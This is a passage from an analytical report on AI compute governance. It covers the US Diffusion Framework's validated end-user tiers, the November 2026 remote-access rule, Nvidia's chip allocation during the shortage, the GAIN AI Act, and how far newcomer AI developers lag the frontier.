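A company could avoid the country cap by becoming a validated end user, which BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) described two kinds of validated end user.

A universal validated end user had to be headquartered in the top tier. A single authorisation would let it build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

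A company from any country not under an arms embargo could become a national validated end user. It got a separate authorisation for each country where it wanted to build, with a ceiling that rose in stages to about 320,000 H100s. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, as an example of a firm that might apply.

| Route into a second-tier country | Who could use it | Most H100s in that country | Did the chips use up the country's cap? |
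|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | Any buyer outside the bottom tier | 1,699 per buyer per year | No |
| Ordinary licence | Any buyer outside the bottom tier | 49,901 for all buyers together, or 99,802 with a government agreement | Yes |
| National status | Companies from the top two tiers | About 320,000 per company | No |
| Universal status | Companies from the top tier | 7% of the company's own total | No |

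Either status came with 19 sets of conditions and needed the agreement of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments. Applicants had to show, among other things, that they had no ties to foreign militaries and did not depend on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and important networking equipment. Universal users had to report their stock of chips twice a year, and national users also had to submit a customer list.

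### Sixty thousand chips in one country

Suppose a hyperscaler with 2 million H100-equivalents and a local cloud company with 5,000 each want 60,000 more in the same second-tier country. The hyperscaler has universal status, so it may place up to 7% of its stock, or 140,000, in that country and keep up to 25% outside the top tier. If it already has 300,000 chips elsewhere in the second tier, the new total of 360,000 is about 18% of its stock, so it doesn't need any new permission.

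The local company could buy 1,699 chips a year without a licence, or about 5,100 by the end of 2027. With ordinary licences, it could buy at most 49,901, and only if nobody else in the country bought any. If its government had signed an agreement with Washington, the company could get its 60,000 as long as other buyers took fewer than 40,000.

National status would let the local company lawfully match the hyperscaler at home, since 60,000 is less than a fifth of the final ceiling. It would first need approval from four departments, and Patel and colleagues thought its government would probably also need an agreement with Washington. The company would have to apply again to build in a neighbouring country.

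The wait would matter more to the local company than the paperwork. At $20,000 each, 60,000 chips cost $1.2 billion, so even $10 million of compliance costs would add less than 1%. But if each chip could earn $2 an hour, an invented but plausible price, a six-month delay would cost the company more than $500 million in sales. Some customers would sign contracts with the hyperscaler during the delay. Others could rent chips in Japan or Virginia, which would limit how far the hyperscaler could raise its prices. A bank that had to keep its data inside the country would have fewer alternatives.

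The cap also gave governments a reason to invite in American cloud companies. Rhodium Group pointed out that a second-tier country could get around its cap by working with a cloud company that the US government had vetted. A government that wanted 200,000 chips in the country before 2028 could either back a local firm's uncertain application or sign with a hyperscaler that was already authorised.

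### Seven per cent of what

The limit on universal users was a percentage, so it gave large companies more room than small ones.

| H100-equivalents the company has worldwide | Most it could place in one second-tier country | Most it could place in the whole second tier |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 17,500 | 62,500 |
| 860,000 | 60,200 | 215,000 |
| 2 million | 140,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 million | 350,000 | 1.25 million |

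A neocloud with 250,000 chips could not have placed 60,000 of them in one second-tier country under universal status, even if it was American and met every security condition. It would have needed national status, like a local company. Universal status allowed more chips in one country than national status only for companies with more than about 4.6 million chips in total. Epoch AI estimates that only Google had that many at the end of 2025.

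For most companies, the advantage of universal status was therefore convenience, because one approval covered every country and no government had to sign anything. This is most useful to companies building in many countries at once, which are again the largest ones.

Glueck pointed out that, under the percentage limit, a company that installed a million chips in the United States to run video games could place another 70,000 in Malaysia, although the games had nothing to do with security there. The danger from those 70,000 chips doesn't depend on how many their owner has in the United States. But the limit is also meant to keep most of the world's compute in the United States and allied countries, which BIS described as one of the rule's aims.

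### Who would have gained

Patel and colleagues called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They expected it to reduce total chip shipments only slightly, and to move chips from foreign operators to American hyperscalers abroad, or back to the United States. They predicted that the hyperscalers would be approved quickly and easily and would meet the percentage limits without difficulty.

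They also expected most of the largest neoclouds, including CoreWeave, G42 and Nebius, to be unaffected, because these companies would keep expanding in top-tier countries and get licences for second-tier ones. Both predictions can be right if the companies that lose out are smaller. The analysis names data-centre operators with large projects in Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East. Malaysia alone was building about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, as much as Meta had used worldwide to serve its users at the beginning of 2024.

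Some of that loss would have been intentional. Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were renting chips outside China, and Patel and colleagues thought some of the new projects existed to serve such demand. When a Malaysian operator loses a Chinese customer that the rule aims to cut off, the loss adds to entrenchment only if the operator could have found other customers and the cap stopped it from serving them.

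An expected gain for three companies does not prove that they steered the regulator. Oracle would also have been eligible for universal status, and it campaigned against the rule. In December, Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, objected to a draft's country quotas and its reporting duties on approved companies. In January, Oracle complained in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that universal status would tie cloud companies to BIS "in perpetuity". The February post listed Oracle beside Google, Amazon and Microsoft as a company that might apply.

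Some of Oracle's objections concerned cost. Approved data centres would have had to meet FedRAMP High, a set of security requirements for American government data, even in allied countries. Glueck said that no data centre abroad met it, because it requires sites to be under American jurisdiction. If BIS had applied that requirement literally, nobody could have used universal status abroad. Patel and colleagues expected a less strict reading, and no application ever tested which view was right.

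His warning that most countries would receive no chips from approved American companies is less convincing. He divided the 25% of its chips that a company could place in the second tier by the 7% it could place in any one country, and got about three and a half countries. But 7% was a maximum, so a company with 2 million chips could have put 1% of them, or 20,000, in each of 25 countries.

Oracle's size may explain its opposition better than its stated reasons do. Its cloud business was smaller than those of the three companies SemiAnalysis named, so the same percentage limit would have allowed it fewer chips in every country where it competed with them. The rule could have helped Oracle against local rivals while hurting it against these larger American companies. Oracle's opposition suggests that it was more worried about the American companies, or that it thought the costs exceeded any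 gain.

### Why officials trusted these companies

BIS had security reasons for preferring known companies. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited government assessments that advanced AI could help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks. The framework also described large benefits from the same models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions".

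Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who also co-wrote the compute governance paper by Sastry and colleagues, described the practical problem in the podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). Smugglers could buy chips in a neighbouring country and take them over the border, or a Chinese company could rent the chips remotely. Officials needed to know where the chips were and who was using them, and a large cloud company can get both from its own records.

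Glueck made the same point while arguing against the rule, writing that a cloud provider owns and runs the chips, so "we know exactly where these GPUs are". This is a good reason to trust cloud companies over buyers who might resell their chips. It applies to a careful Malaysian cloud company as well as to Amazon, though American officials can more easily inspect and punish Amazon.

The think tank CSIS was more cautious. Its paper *The AI Diffusion Framework* observed that hyperscalers and neoclouds choose sites for cheap power and financial incentives, and that chips can leak from each new site abroad. Approved companies therefore need monitoring too, which was the purpose of the twice-yearly reports.

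Rhodium inferred that, besides protecting security, the rule was meant to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer enough chips of its own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* praised the programme for keeping American and allied firms the "partner of choice" for building data centres. On this reading, the advantage for American cloud companies was intended. Anthropic, which rents much of its compute from Google and Amazon, supported the framework in a submission to the government, arguing that it would protect America's lead in computing power.

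Heim and Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, saw another benefit in the framework's publication of its conditions for everybody. Before the rule, companies negotiated the conditions for large sales to some countries in private, as Microsoft and G42 did for their data centres in the Emirates. Publication most helps applicants without connections in Washington, who can at least read what the government wants.

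The main argument that the rule would backfire was that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers, weakening the American cloud companies. In early 2025 a quick shift was unlikely. Heim put Huawei's best chip at least four years behind Nvidia's and had found only two models trained on Huawei's chips among roughly 250 whose hardware was known. He thought someone should repeat the assessment every year.

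### Limits on foreign developers

The framework also applied to AI developers. BIS placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but let companies from top-tier countries deploy their own models in most of the world without a licence. According to Patel and colleagues, companies from other countries could not use the chips to train models above that threshold.

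The threshold would have risen automatically, because BIS exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models, which would have partly solved the problem of fixed thresholds becoming outdated. BIS also left developers free to publish weights. Glueck found this absurd, since the same model would be controlled if its developer kept it closed but not if the developer published it. The exemption for published weights was valuable to entrants that release them.

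A second-tier developer that wanted to own its compute would also have fallen further behind each year. The 320,000 chips allowed under national status equal about 18% of what OpenAI had in December 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If OpenAI's compute triples each year, they would equal about 2% of its total by the end of 2027. The developer could have exceeded the limit by building in several countries or renting from an American cloud company, but renting would have made it a customer of the hyperscalers rather than a possible rival.

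### From the rescission to the November rule

Companies did not have to comply with the AI diffusion rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The decision followed protests from industry and allied governments. BIS promised a replacement but withdrew a draft in March 2026, leaving companies unsure for another eight months which parts of the old framework still mattered.

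BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which appeared in November 2026, formally abolishes and replaces the Diffusion Framework. The replacement has no worldwide caps or validated tiers. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Two of its provisions matter for cloud companies.

An interim final rule from BIS closes a gap in the export controls on remote access to advanced chips. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide significant compute to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for significant compute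 is a combined performance rating of 12 million, equal to about 758 H100s, and linked data centres count together. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

The other provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted. Companies are exempt if they or their ultimate parent have American headquarters and the reporting requirements are met.

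### Nationality or size

The exemption has no minimum company size, so a ten-person American start-up can receive chips in Malaysia on the same terms as Microsoft, while Singapore's largest telecoms company needs a licence. Lawyers call the exempt companies "qualifying", and a company qualifies if it has an American headquarters and a report is filed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whoever exports or transfers the chips must file the report. A chip seller that files hundreds of reports can spread the cost over many customers, so the requirement should not burden a small cloud company much more than a large one.

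The table shows how each of the two rules would treat hypothetical companies that each want to add 60,000 H100s in Malaysia and have no Chinese customers. All of the companies are assumed to be ones that would have met the 2025 security conditions.

| Company | Diffusion Framework | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American hyperscaler with 2 million chips | Universal status was enough | No licence, but a report |
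| American neocloud with 250,000 chips | Needed national status, because universal status allowed only about 17,500 | No licence, but a report |
| Dutch neocloud with 250,000 chips | Same as the American neocloud | Licence |
| Malaysian cloud company with 5,000 chips | Needed national status, or a doubled country cap | Licence |

The November rule is better for smaller American companies than the framework was, but worse for European ones, which lost the privileges they had as allies. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, has an advantage over Nebius, a Dutch one, that it would not have had in 2025. The rule could slightly reduce the hyperscalers' lead within the American industry, but they will still use the exemption most because they build most of the American data centres abroad.

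Switzerland was in the second tier in 2025 but is not one of the five countries on the new list, so a Swiss cloud company can now buy 60,000 chips without a licence, as long as it does not rent too many of them to Chinese firms. The framework would have required the company to apply for national status or compete for a share of the Swiss cap.

A company's nationality is a rough measure of security. An American parent company is easier to investigate, and its executives have more to fear from American prosecutors. But a newly formed front company in Texas could pass the headquarters test while an established bank in Singapore failed it, so the reports will have to show who really controls the chips. The remote-access provision, which covers the risk that depends least on the owner's nationality, applies to American owners too. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia that rents 1,000 H100s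 to a Chinese developer still needs a licence for its chips.

Companies that need a licence may also prefer the published conditions of 2025. A Malaysian company could have read the 19 sets of conditions and planned for them. A licence depends more on how officials judge a particular sale, which favours companies they already know. Neither rule gave American buyers first claim on scarce chips, which is a different kind of preference.

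### What an unenforced rule can show

The US government never enforced the Diffusion Framework, so there is no record of approvals against which to check forecasts of its effects. SemiAnalysis predicted that hyperscalers would get through quickly and that the largest neoclouds would be unaffected, while Oracle predicted that nobody could meet the conditions. Either may have been right. Nobody knows how long local cloud companies would have waited for national status or how many would have been refused.

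The largest American hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose during 2024 and 2025 without the framework's caps in place, so the caps also can't explain that rise.

The rule could still have changed behaviour before its compliance date, because shipments after 13 January already counted towards the caps. In a country that had previously needed no licences, one buyer could lawfully have imported 60,000 chips in March and used up everyone else's allowance. A more cautious buyer might have postponed its order until it knew whether it would get approved status. Orders from second-tier countries between January and May 2025 might show which reaction was more common, but they would be hard to interpret because DeepSeek's success unsettled the market in the same months and buyers could guess that a new administration would drop the rule.

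The text shows that officials were willing to let the size of a company's existing stock of computing power determine how much it could build abroad. They did so for reasons of security and national advantage, which the companies need not have suggested. This supports the critics' claim that compute governance can entrench incumbents by design, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

Researchers could measure the effects of the November rule by comparing the American-owned share of new data centres in Malaysia or Brazil with the share in similar countries that are not on the list, and by counting how many days foreign applicants wait for a licence. The comparison will be imperfect, because projects that leave Malaysia may go to its neighbours and change the figures there too. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still alter the exemption. The exemption will save American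 companies little more than paperwork if a Singaporean company usually gets its licence within a few weeks, but if it waits as long as the local company in the example, American companies will sign up its customers first.

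## Chip shortages and who gets served first

A company with permission to buy AI chips still has to find a seller with chips to spare. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that its customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling in the next financial year, but that it could increase supply by only about 70% (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). On those figures Nvidia can fill about 85% of the demand it expects, and it thinks the shortage will last at least until the end of January 2028. No law determines which customers go without, so Nvidia decides, within the limits of what its suppliers can make.

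### Memory, packaging and early orders

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A factory joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of this memory, and TSMC does most of the packaging. New plants take years to build. In 2026, memory prices rose more than Nvidia had expected, and the company told investors that prices would rise further in 2027.

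Nvidia copes with shortages by ordering far ahead. Its commitments to suppliers, mainly for memory and factory capacity, grew from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). By late October they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A start-up with a better chip design depends on the same memory makers and can buy only what Nvidia and the other big buyers have left.

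Orders from Nvidia's largest customers also leave fewer chips for other buyers. In August, Amazon agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia processors by mid-2028. Gaurav Sharma, who runs io.net, says that Nvidia has $1 trillion of orders for its current and next generations of chips, and that hyperscalers and frontier laboratories placed most of them. His company pools idle chips and rents them out, so he gains if customers believe they can't get chips through the normal channels. But his account fits Nvidia's own statement that supply is the limit.

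Buyers also need somewhere to put the chips. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the August call that buyers often have to secure sites with a finished building and a power connection two or three years ahead. A start-up that raised its first money this spring could not have booked a site in 2024.

### Credit and prepayment

Most start-ups rent their chips, and the rental companies want money in advance. SemiAnalysis's published prices are based on customers prepaying 25% of any contract lasting three months or more. Renting 5,000 H100s for a year at $2.35 per chip per hour, the going rate in March 2026, costs about $103 million, and the start-up would have to pay $26 million of that before training anything.

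While the start-up lends money to its supplier, Nvidia in effect lent money to certain large customers with investment-grade credit ratings by giving them longer to pay for big orders.

Credit also affects who can buy chips. Nvidia expects about a quarter of next year's business to come from AI laboratories that it supports with its own balance sheet, and the rest from investment-grade customers or companies backed by one. A young developer therefore needs Nvidia's help, a rich backer, or a cloud company willing to rent it chips.

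A seller could avoid these judgements by raising the price until demand fell to 85% of its original level. Nvidia does not seem to do that. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 75% in the summer. It expected the margin to fall to between 71% and 72% by the winter because memory costs were rising before its own price increases took effect. A company selling each chip to the highest bidder would have had no reason to delay those increases. Holding prices down keeps large customers loyal and lets Nvidia choose among them.

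The terms of compute deals are mostly private. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) lists preferential access, long-term tie-ins and opaque pricing among the ways compute becomes a barrier to competition, and describes them as hard to observe.

### Nvidia's money in its customers

Nvidia also decides who can afford its chips by investing in customers or guaranteeing their bills. The table shows its main forms of support in the summer of 2026.

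| Support | Who gets it | Amount | What Nvidia gets in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchases | Frontier AI laboratories | Nearly $50 billion | Part-ownership of its customers |
| Guarantees of rent and power payments | OpenAI, for a site in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | A site that hosts Nvidia hardware almost exclusively |
| Promises to rent capacity that nobody else takes | Neoclouds and similar companies | $36 billion | A share of their revenue if they meet certain criteria |

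Promises to rent capacity help smaller cloud companies, or neoclouds, borrow. Lenders usually want one large tenant committed for many years, which pushes a neocloud towards renting its whole data centre to one large customer. If Nvidia guarantees a minimum income from part of the building, the neocloud can rent the rest to many small customers.

Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI, one of the two best-supplied developers in the world, is nearly three times as large as all its neocloud promises combined. OpenAI's credit rating wasn't high enough to secure such a large site on its own. Nvidia's support therefore makes the cloud market less concentrated but the model market more concentrated.

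### Prices and the largest buyers in 2026

Renters have felt the shortage most directly. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Customers already renting chips by the hour kept them even as prices rose, and new customers could find none.

In early September the hourly price of an H100 reached $3.28, up 22% in a month, because companies that could not get newer chips were turning to a model launched in 2022. Jeong (2026), in *Nvidia's Old H100 Grows Scarce Too* for the Korean outlet iNews24, adds that the price had moved between the mid-$2 range and above $3 within 30 days. A start-up renting 5,000 H100s for a year at $3.28 an hour each would pay about $69 million more than a rival that had signed at $1.70. That difference is more than forty times the $1.5 million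 a year that complying with frontier AI rules might cost.

Prices since then have been mixed. In mid-October neoclouds were renting out H100s at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Customers who sign large contracts may be getting discounts that others don't, although the two figures come from different samples. In late November the rental price of the B200, a newer chip, rose while that of the still newer B300 fell (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)). A shortage can also ease quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that appeared within weeks.

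Nvidia now divides its data-centre sales into those to hyperscalers and those to everyone else. Fortune (2026) gave the figures for the quarter that ended in July. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) gives the figures for the quarter that ended in October, and growth rates from which those for a year earlier can be calculated.

| Buyers | August–October 2025 | May–July 2026 | August–October 2026 |
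|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $35.1 billion (69%) | $48.7 billion (55%) | $60.1 billion (56%) |
| Everyone else | $16.1 billion (31%) | $40.3 billion (45%) | $47.5 billion (44%) |

The hyperscalers' share fell by 13 percentage points in a year. Nvidia's sales are still concentrated, with three direct customers accounting for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of its financial year (EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026)). But Nvidia did not name them, and its direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these shares are a poor guide to who ends up with the chips.

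### Whether Nvidia has favoured neoclouds

Nvidia has a good reason to want more customers outside the hyperscalers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are all developing chips to replace Nvidia's, while neoclouds design none. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, thinks a varied set of buyers is Nvidia's best defence.

Some of Nvidia's conduct fits that motive. It expects neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. In November it was shipping its newest system, Vera Rubin, to CoreWeave and Nebius as well as to the far larger Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nebius was also due to be the first customer for another new Nvidia system, designed for very fast responses.

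But the neoclouds' growth does not prove that Nvidia gave them priority. "Everyone else" in Nvidia's accounts also includes governments, factories and banks. Hyperscalers rent from neoclouds when they run short, so some of the $47.5 billion paid for chips that hyperscalers will use. Neoclouds' share could also have risen because their customers wanted more and they ordered more chips, even if Nvidia treated all buyers alike. The best evidence would be the fraction of each customer's order that Nvidia delivered on time, but Nvidia does not publish it.

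The trend has also paused. Nvidia predicted in August that customers outside the hyperscalers would drive most of the next quarter's growth, but sales to hyperscalers grew by $11.4 billion and sales to the others by $7.2 billion. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive as well as finance chief, said in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" in supporting neoclouds, which would have to bring their own capital and buildings with power. Tunguz thinks this returns bargaining power to the hyperscalers, because neoclouds don't have as much cash.

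Antitrust law may also have limited Nvidia's help. Sharma reports that Nvidia paused parts of its revenue-sharing programme within weeks of launching it in July, for fear of antitrust scrutiny. Export rules can disadvantage the same customers, as the November rule does YTL AI Cloud, an Nvidia partner in Malaysia.

### What the hyperscalers' own chips change

A company that designs its own chips does not need Nvidia to favor it in a shortage. Google already relies mainly on its own chips, called TPUs. Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. OpenAI and Anthropic are designing chips too, although Nvidia has invested in both.

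Only large users can profitably design their own chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia charges $30,000 for a chip and a customer could have an equally good one made for $12,000 after spending $1.8 billion on the design. The customer saves $18,000 a chip and recovers the design cost after 100,000 chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of more than 1.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. A start-up that needs 10,000 chips would spend $180,000 per chip on the design.

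Chips like Google's TPU give developers such as Anthropic an alternative to Nvidia, though one that their rivals control. These chips do little to relieve the overall shortage because they also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. If memory is the limit, each TPU Google makes may leave Nvidia with fewer chips to sell to neoclouds.

The Ohio agreement shows how Nvidia can respond. OpenAI gets credit that its own finances would not support, and in exchange gives up most of its freedom to install its own chips there.

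### A model with a fixed number of chips

Export controls remove some buyers from the queue for chips. The effect on the remaining buyers depends on how the seller allocates its supply, as a small model can show.

Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100,000 chips a year. At a price of *p* thousand dollars, the numbers of chips that three groups want, in thousands, are

leaders: 120 − 2*p*

entrants: 80 − 2*p*

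foreign buyers: 50 − *p*

If the chips go to the highest bidders, the price settles where total demand equals supply. That means 250 − 5*p* = 100, so *p* is 30. Leaders buy 60,000 chips, and entrants and foreign buyers buy 20,000 each.

Now suppose the government bars the foreign buyers. The remaining demand is 200 − 4*p*, which equals 100 at a price of $25,000. Leaders and entrants each buy 10,000 more chips, which increases entrants' purchases by half but leaders' by only a sixth. In an auction, the freed chips are divided according to how many more each group would buy if the price fell, so entrants' share rises if high prices were what held them back.

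The result is different if the chipmaker keeps the price at $20,000 and rations its chips. At that price the three groups want 150,000 chips in total. Suppose the chipmaker gives them 60,000, 20,000 and 20,000 as before, then offers the 20,000 chips freed by the ban to its best customers first. Leaders want 80,000, so they take all 20,000 of the freed chips.

The chipmaker might also produce less after losing its foreign customers. If output falls to 80,000 chips, the auction price returns to $30,000 and nobody gains. If the lost sales also reduce investment in new capacity and output falls to 72,000, the price rises to $32,000 and both groups get fewer chips than before the ban.

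| Case | Price | Leaders | Entrants | Entrants' share of the two groups' chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | $30,000 at auction, or $20,000 with rationing | 60,000 | 20,000 | 25% |
| Ban, chips go to the highest bidder | $25,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 30% |
| Ban, best customers first | $20,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| Ban, output falls to 72,000 | $32,000 | 56,000 | 16,000 | 22% |

The market for new Nvidia chips looks more like rationing, while the rental market looks more like an auction. A start-up would therefore gain little from a ban when Nvidia fills orders, but might benefit later if hyperscalers and neoclouds rented out the extra chips and prices fell.

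Rationing does not always favour the leaders. If they already had every chip they wanted, the freed chips would go to whoever was next in line. But the leaders do not seem to be near that point. Vipra and Myers West report in *Computational Power and AI* that even Microsoft was rationing access to its own hardware in 2023, and in 2026 hyperscalers are renting from neoclouds.

Chip output is unlikely to fall while the shortage lasts. Nvidia forecasts 70% growth on the assumption that it sells no data-centre chips to China, so it expects to sell everything it can make to other customers. Export controls can still waste chips designed for one market. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use. In the longer term, losing China could leave Nvidia with less money for research and its suppliers with less reason to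 build factories, but demand elsewhere has so far hidden any such effect.

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, promoted the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced AI chips. To sell these chips to China or other countries under American arms embargoes, a seller would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first, had no backlog of American orders, and was not giving the foreign buyer better terms.

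Microsoft and Anthropic supported the proposal, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly told Senate staff that it did too. Nvidia opposed it, saying that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. White House officials also lobbied against the bill. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but congressional negotiators left it out of the final text in December.

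Nvidia would find it harder to make its objection now. When a company can fill only 85% of its orders, selling a chip abroad leaves an American order unfilled, unless the exported chip uses parts that no American customer wants. Under the act's backlog condition, the shortage would have effectively banned sales to China.

The act would have given Amazon and a ten-person American start-up the same formal priority over a Chinese buyer, but Nvidia would still have decided which American buyer got the chips. In the model, this is the case in which the best customers are served first. Two of the largest buyers supported the act, which suggests that they expected to be those customers, though their support might also have reflected concern about China. A rule to protect entrants would have needed a further condition, such as reserving a share of the freed chips for buyers below a certain size.

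### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The Trump administration then moved the other way. On 15 January 2026 BIS replaced its near-automatic refusal of licences for China with case-by-case review, for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out the conditions, several of which protect American supply:

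- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay or deprive any American customer's order for advanced chips.
- Production for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.

An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before each shipment. The administration tied a 25% tariff on chips of this class to its plan to take a quarter of the sales revenue. It exempted imports for American data centres and start-ups from the tariff.

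Nvidia welcomed the opening. David Sacks, then at the White House, defended it, arguing that American chips would slow Huawei's growth. Members of Congress from both parties objected, and Dario Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

The cap is looser than it sounds. If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it can send 500,000 to China, a third of the two countries' total. The condition on delayed orders is much stricter as written, because almost any sale could delay somebody's order when chips are this scarce. Officials have granted licences anyway, perhaps because they see the H200 as an old model that American buyers no longer compete for, though the rising price of the even older H100 casts doubt on that.

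Sales of H200s to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between May and July, or under $900 million, which at $30,000 each would be fewer than 30,000 chips. Sending all of them to American start-ups instead would hardly have eased the shortage. Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying H200s, so the low sales do not prove that the American conditions worked.

The 50% cap could matter more to new chipmakers than to Nvidia, which has large American sales to count towards it. An American start-up that sold 2,000 chips at home could sell only 1,000 in China, even if its best early customers were there, and it would have to prove that it had not neglected any American orders.

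### How much of the lead comes from controls

Before the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, China and the other restricted countries accounted for about 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. That share can be used to roughly estimate how much the controls have helped companies that can still buy the chips.

At the end of 2025 the five largest American hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute, Chinese companies just over 5% and everyone else about 24%. Suppose that without export controls the Chinese share would have been 20% and the world total the same. If the chips that Chinese companies would have bought went to other buyers in proportion to what they already had, each of those buyers now owns about 19% more compute than it would have, and the hyperscalers still own about 3 times as much as the smaller non-Chinese owners combined. If the hyperscalers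 got all of those chips, they would have owned only about 2.3 times as much without the controls.

Even on the assumption least favourable to the controls, the hyperscalers would have been far ahead without them. They had the cash and credit to order years in advance, and Nvidia expects the five biggest to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026. Over the past year, their share of Nvidia's sales fell sharply while most of the controls were still in place. For an American or European start-up, prepaying and getting a place in the queue are much larger obstacles than any export rule.

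US export controls explain much of the American leaders' hardware advantage over Chinese developers, at least for the years before Beijing began to discourage purchases. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have the money to buy far more American chips than Washington has allowed, and in an open market Nvidia would have wanted them as customers.

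## New frontier developers since 2023

Chinese developers have come within months of the American leaders with a small fraction of their chips, and other companies founded since 2023 have also trained models close to the best. Newcomers kept arriving as compute governance grew, so critics cannot cite a lack of them as evidence that the rules entrench incumbents. But most of these newcomers reached this level before any rule on frontier models applied to them.

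### Months behind the best model

Whether a company counts as a frontier developer depends on how large a lag is acceptable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, on a scale where GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. A newcomer's lag is the time between its model's release and that of the first model to score at least as high. The table applies this measure to the main newcomers, using Epoch AI's scores and excluding OpenAI's slower, more expensive "pro" versions.

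| Newcomer's model | Released | Score | First model to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | OpenAI o1, December 2024 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.9 | OpenAI o1-mini, September 2024 | 8 |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.1 | OpenAI o3, April 2025 | 3 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | OpenAI o3, April 2025 | 7 |
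| xAI Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | Google Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 9 |

If reaching the frontier means releasing a model no more than six months behind the leaders' trend, DeepSeek, xAI and Moonshot have all reached it. Mistral came within about five months of the trend in July 2024 but was almost 18 months behind by February 2026. A three-month limit would include only DeepSeek and xAI, while a nine-month limit would include every model in the table.

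The lags are approximate. The leaders' best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the uncertainty interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 10 points wide, equal to more than eight months of progress at that rate. The measure also understates R1's lag, because R1 beat o1-mini, then four months old, but scored 3 points below o1. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

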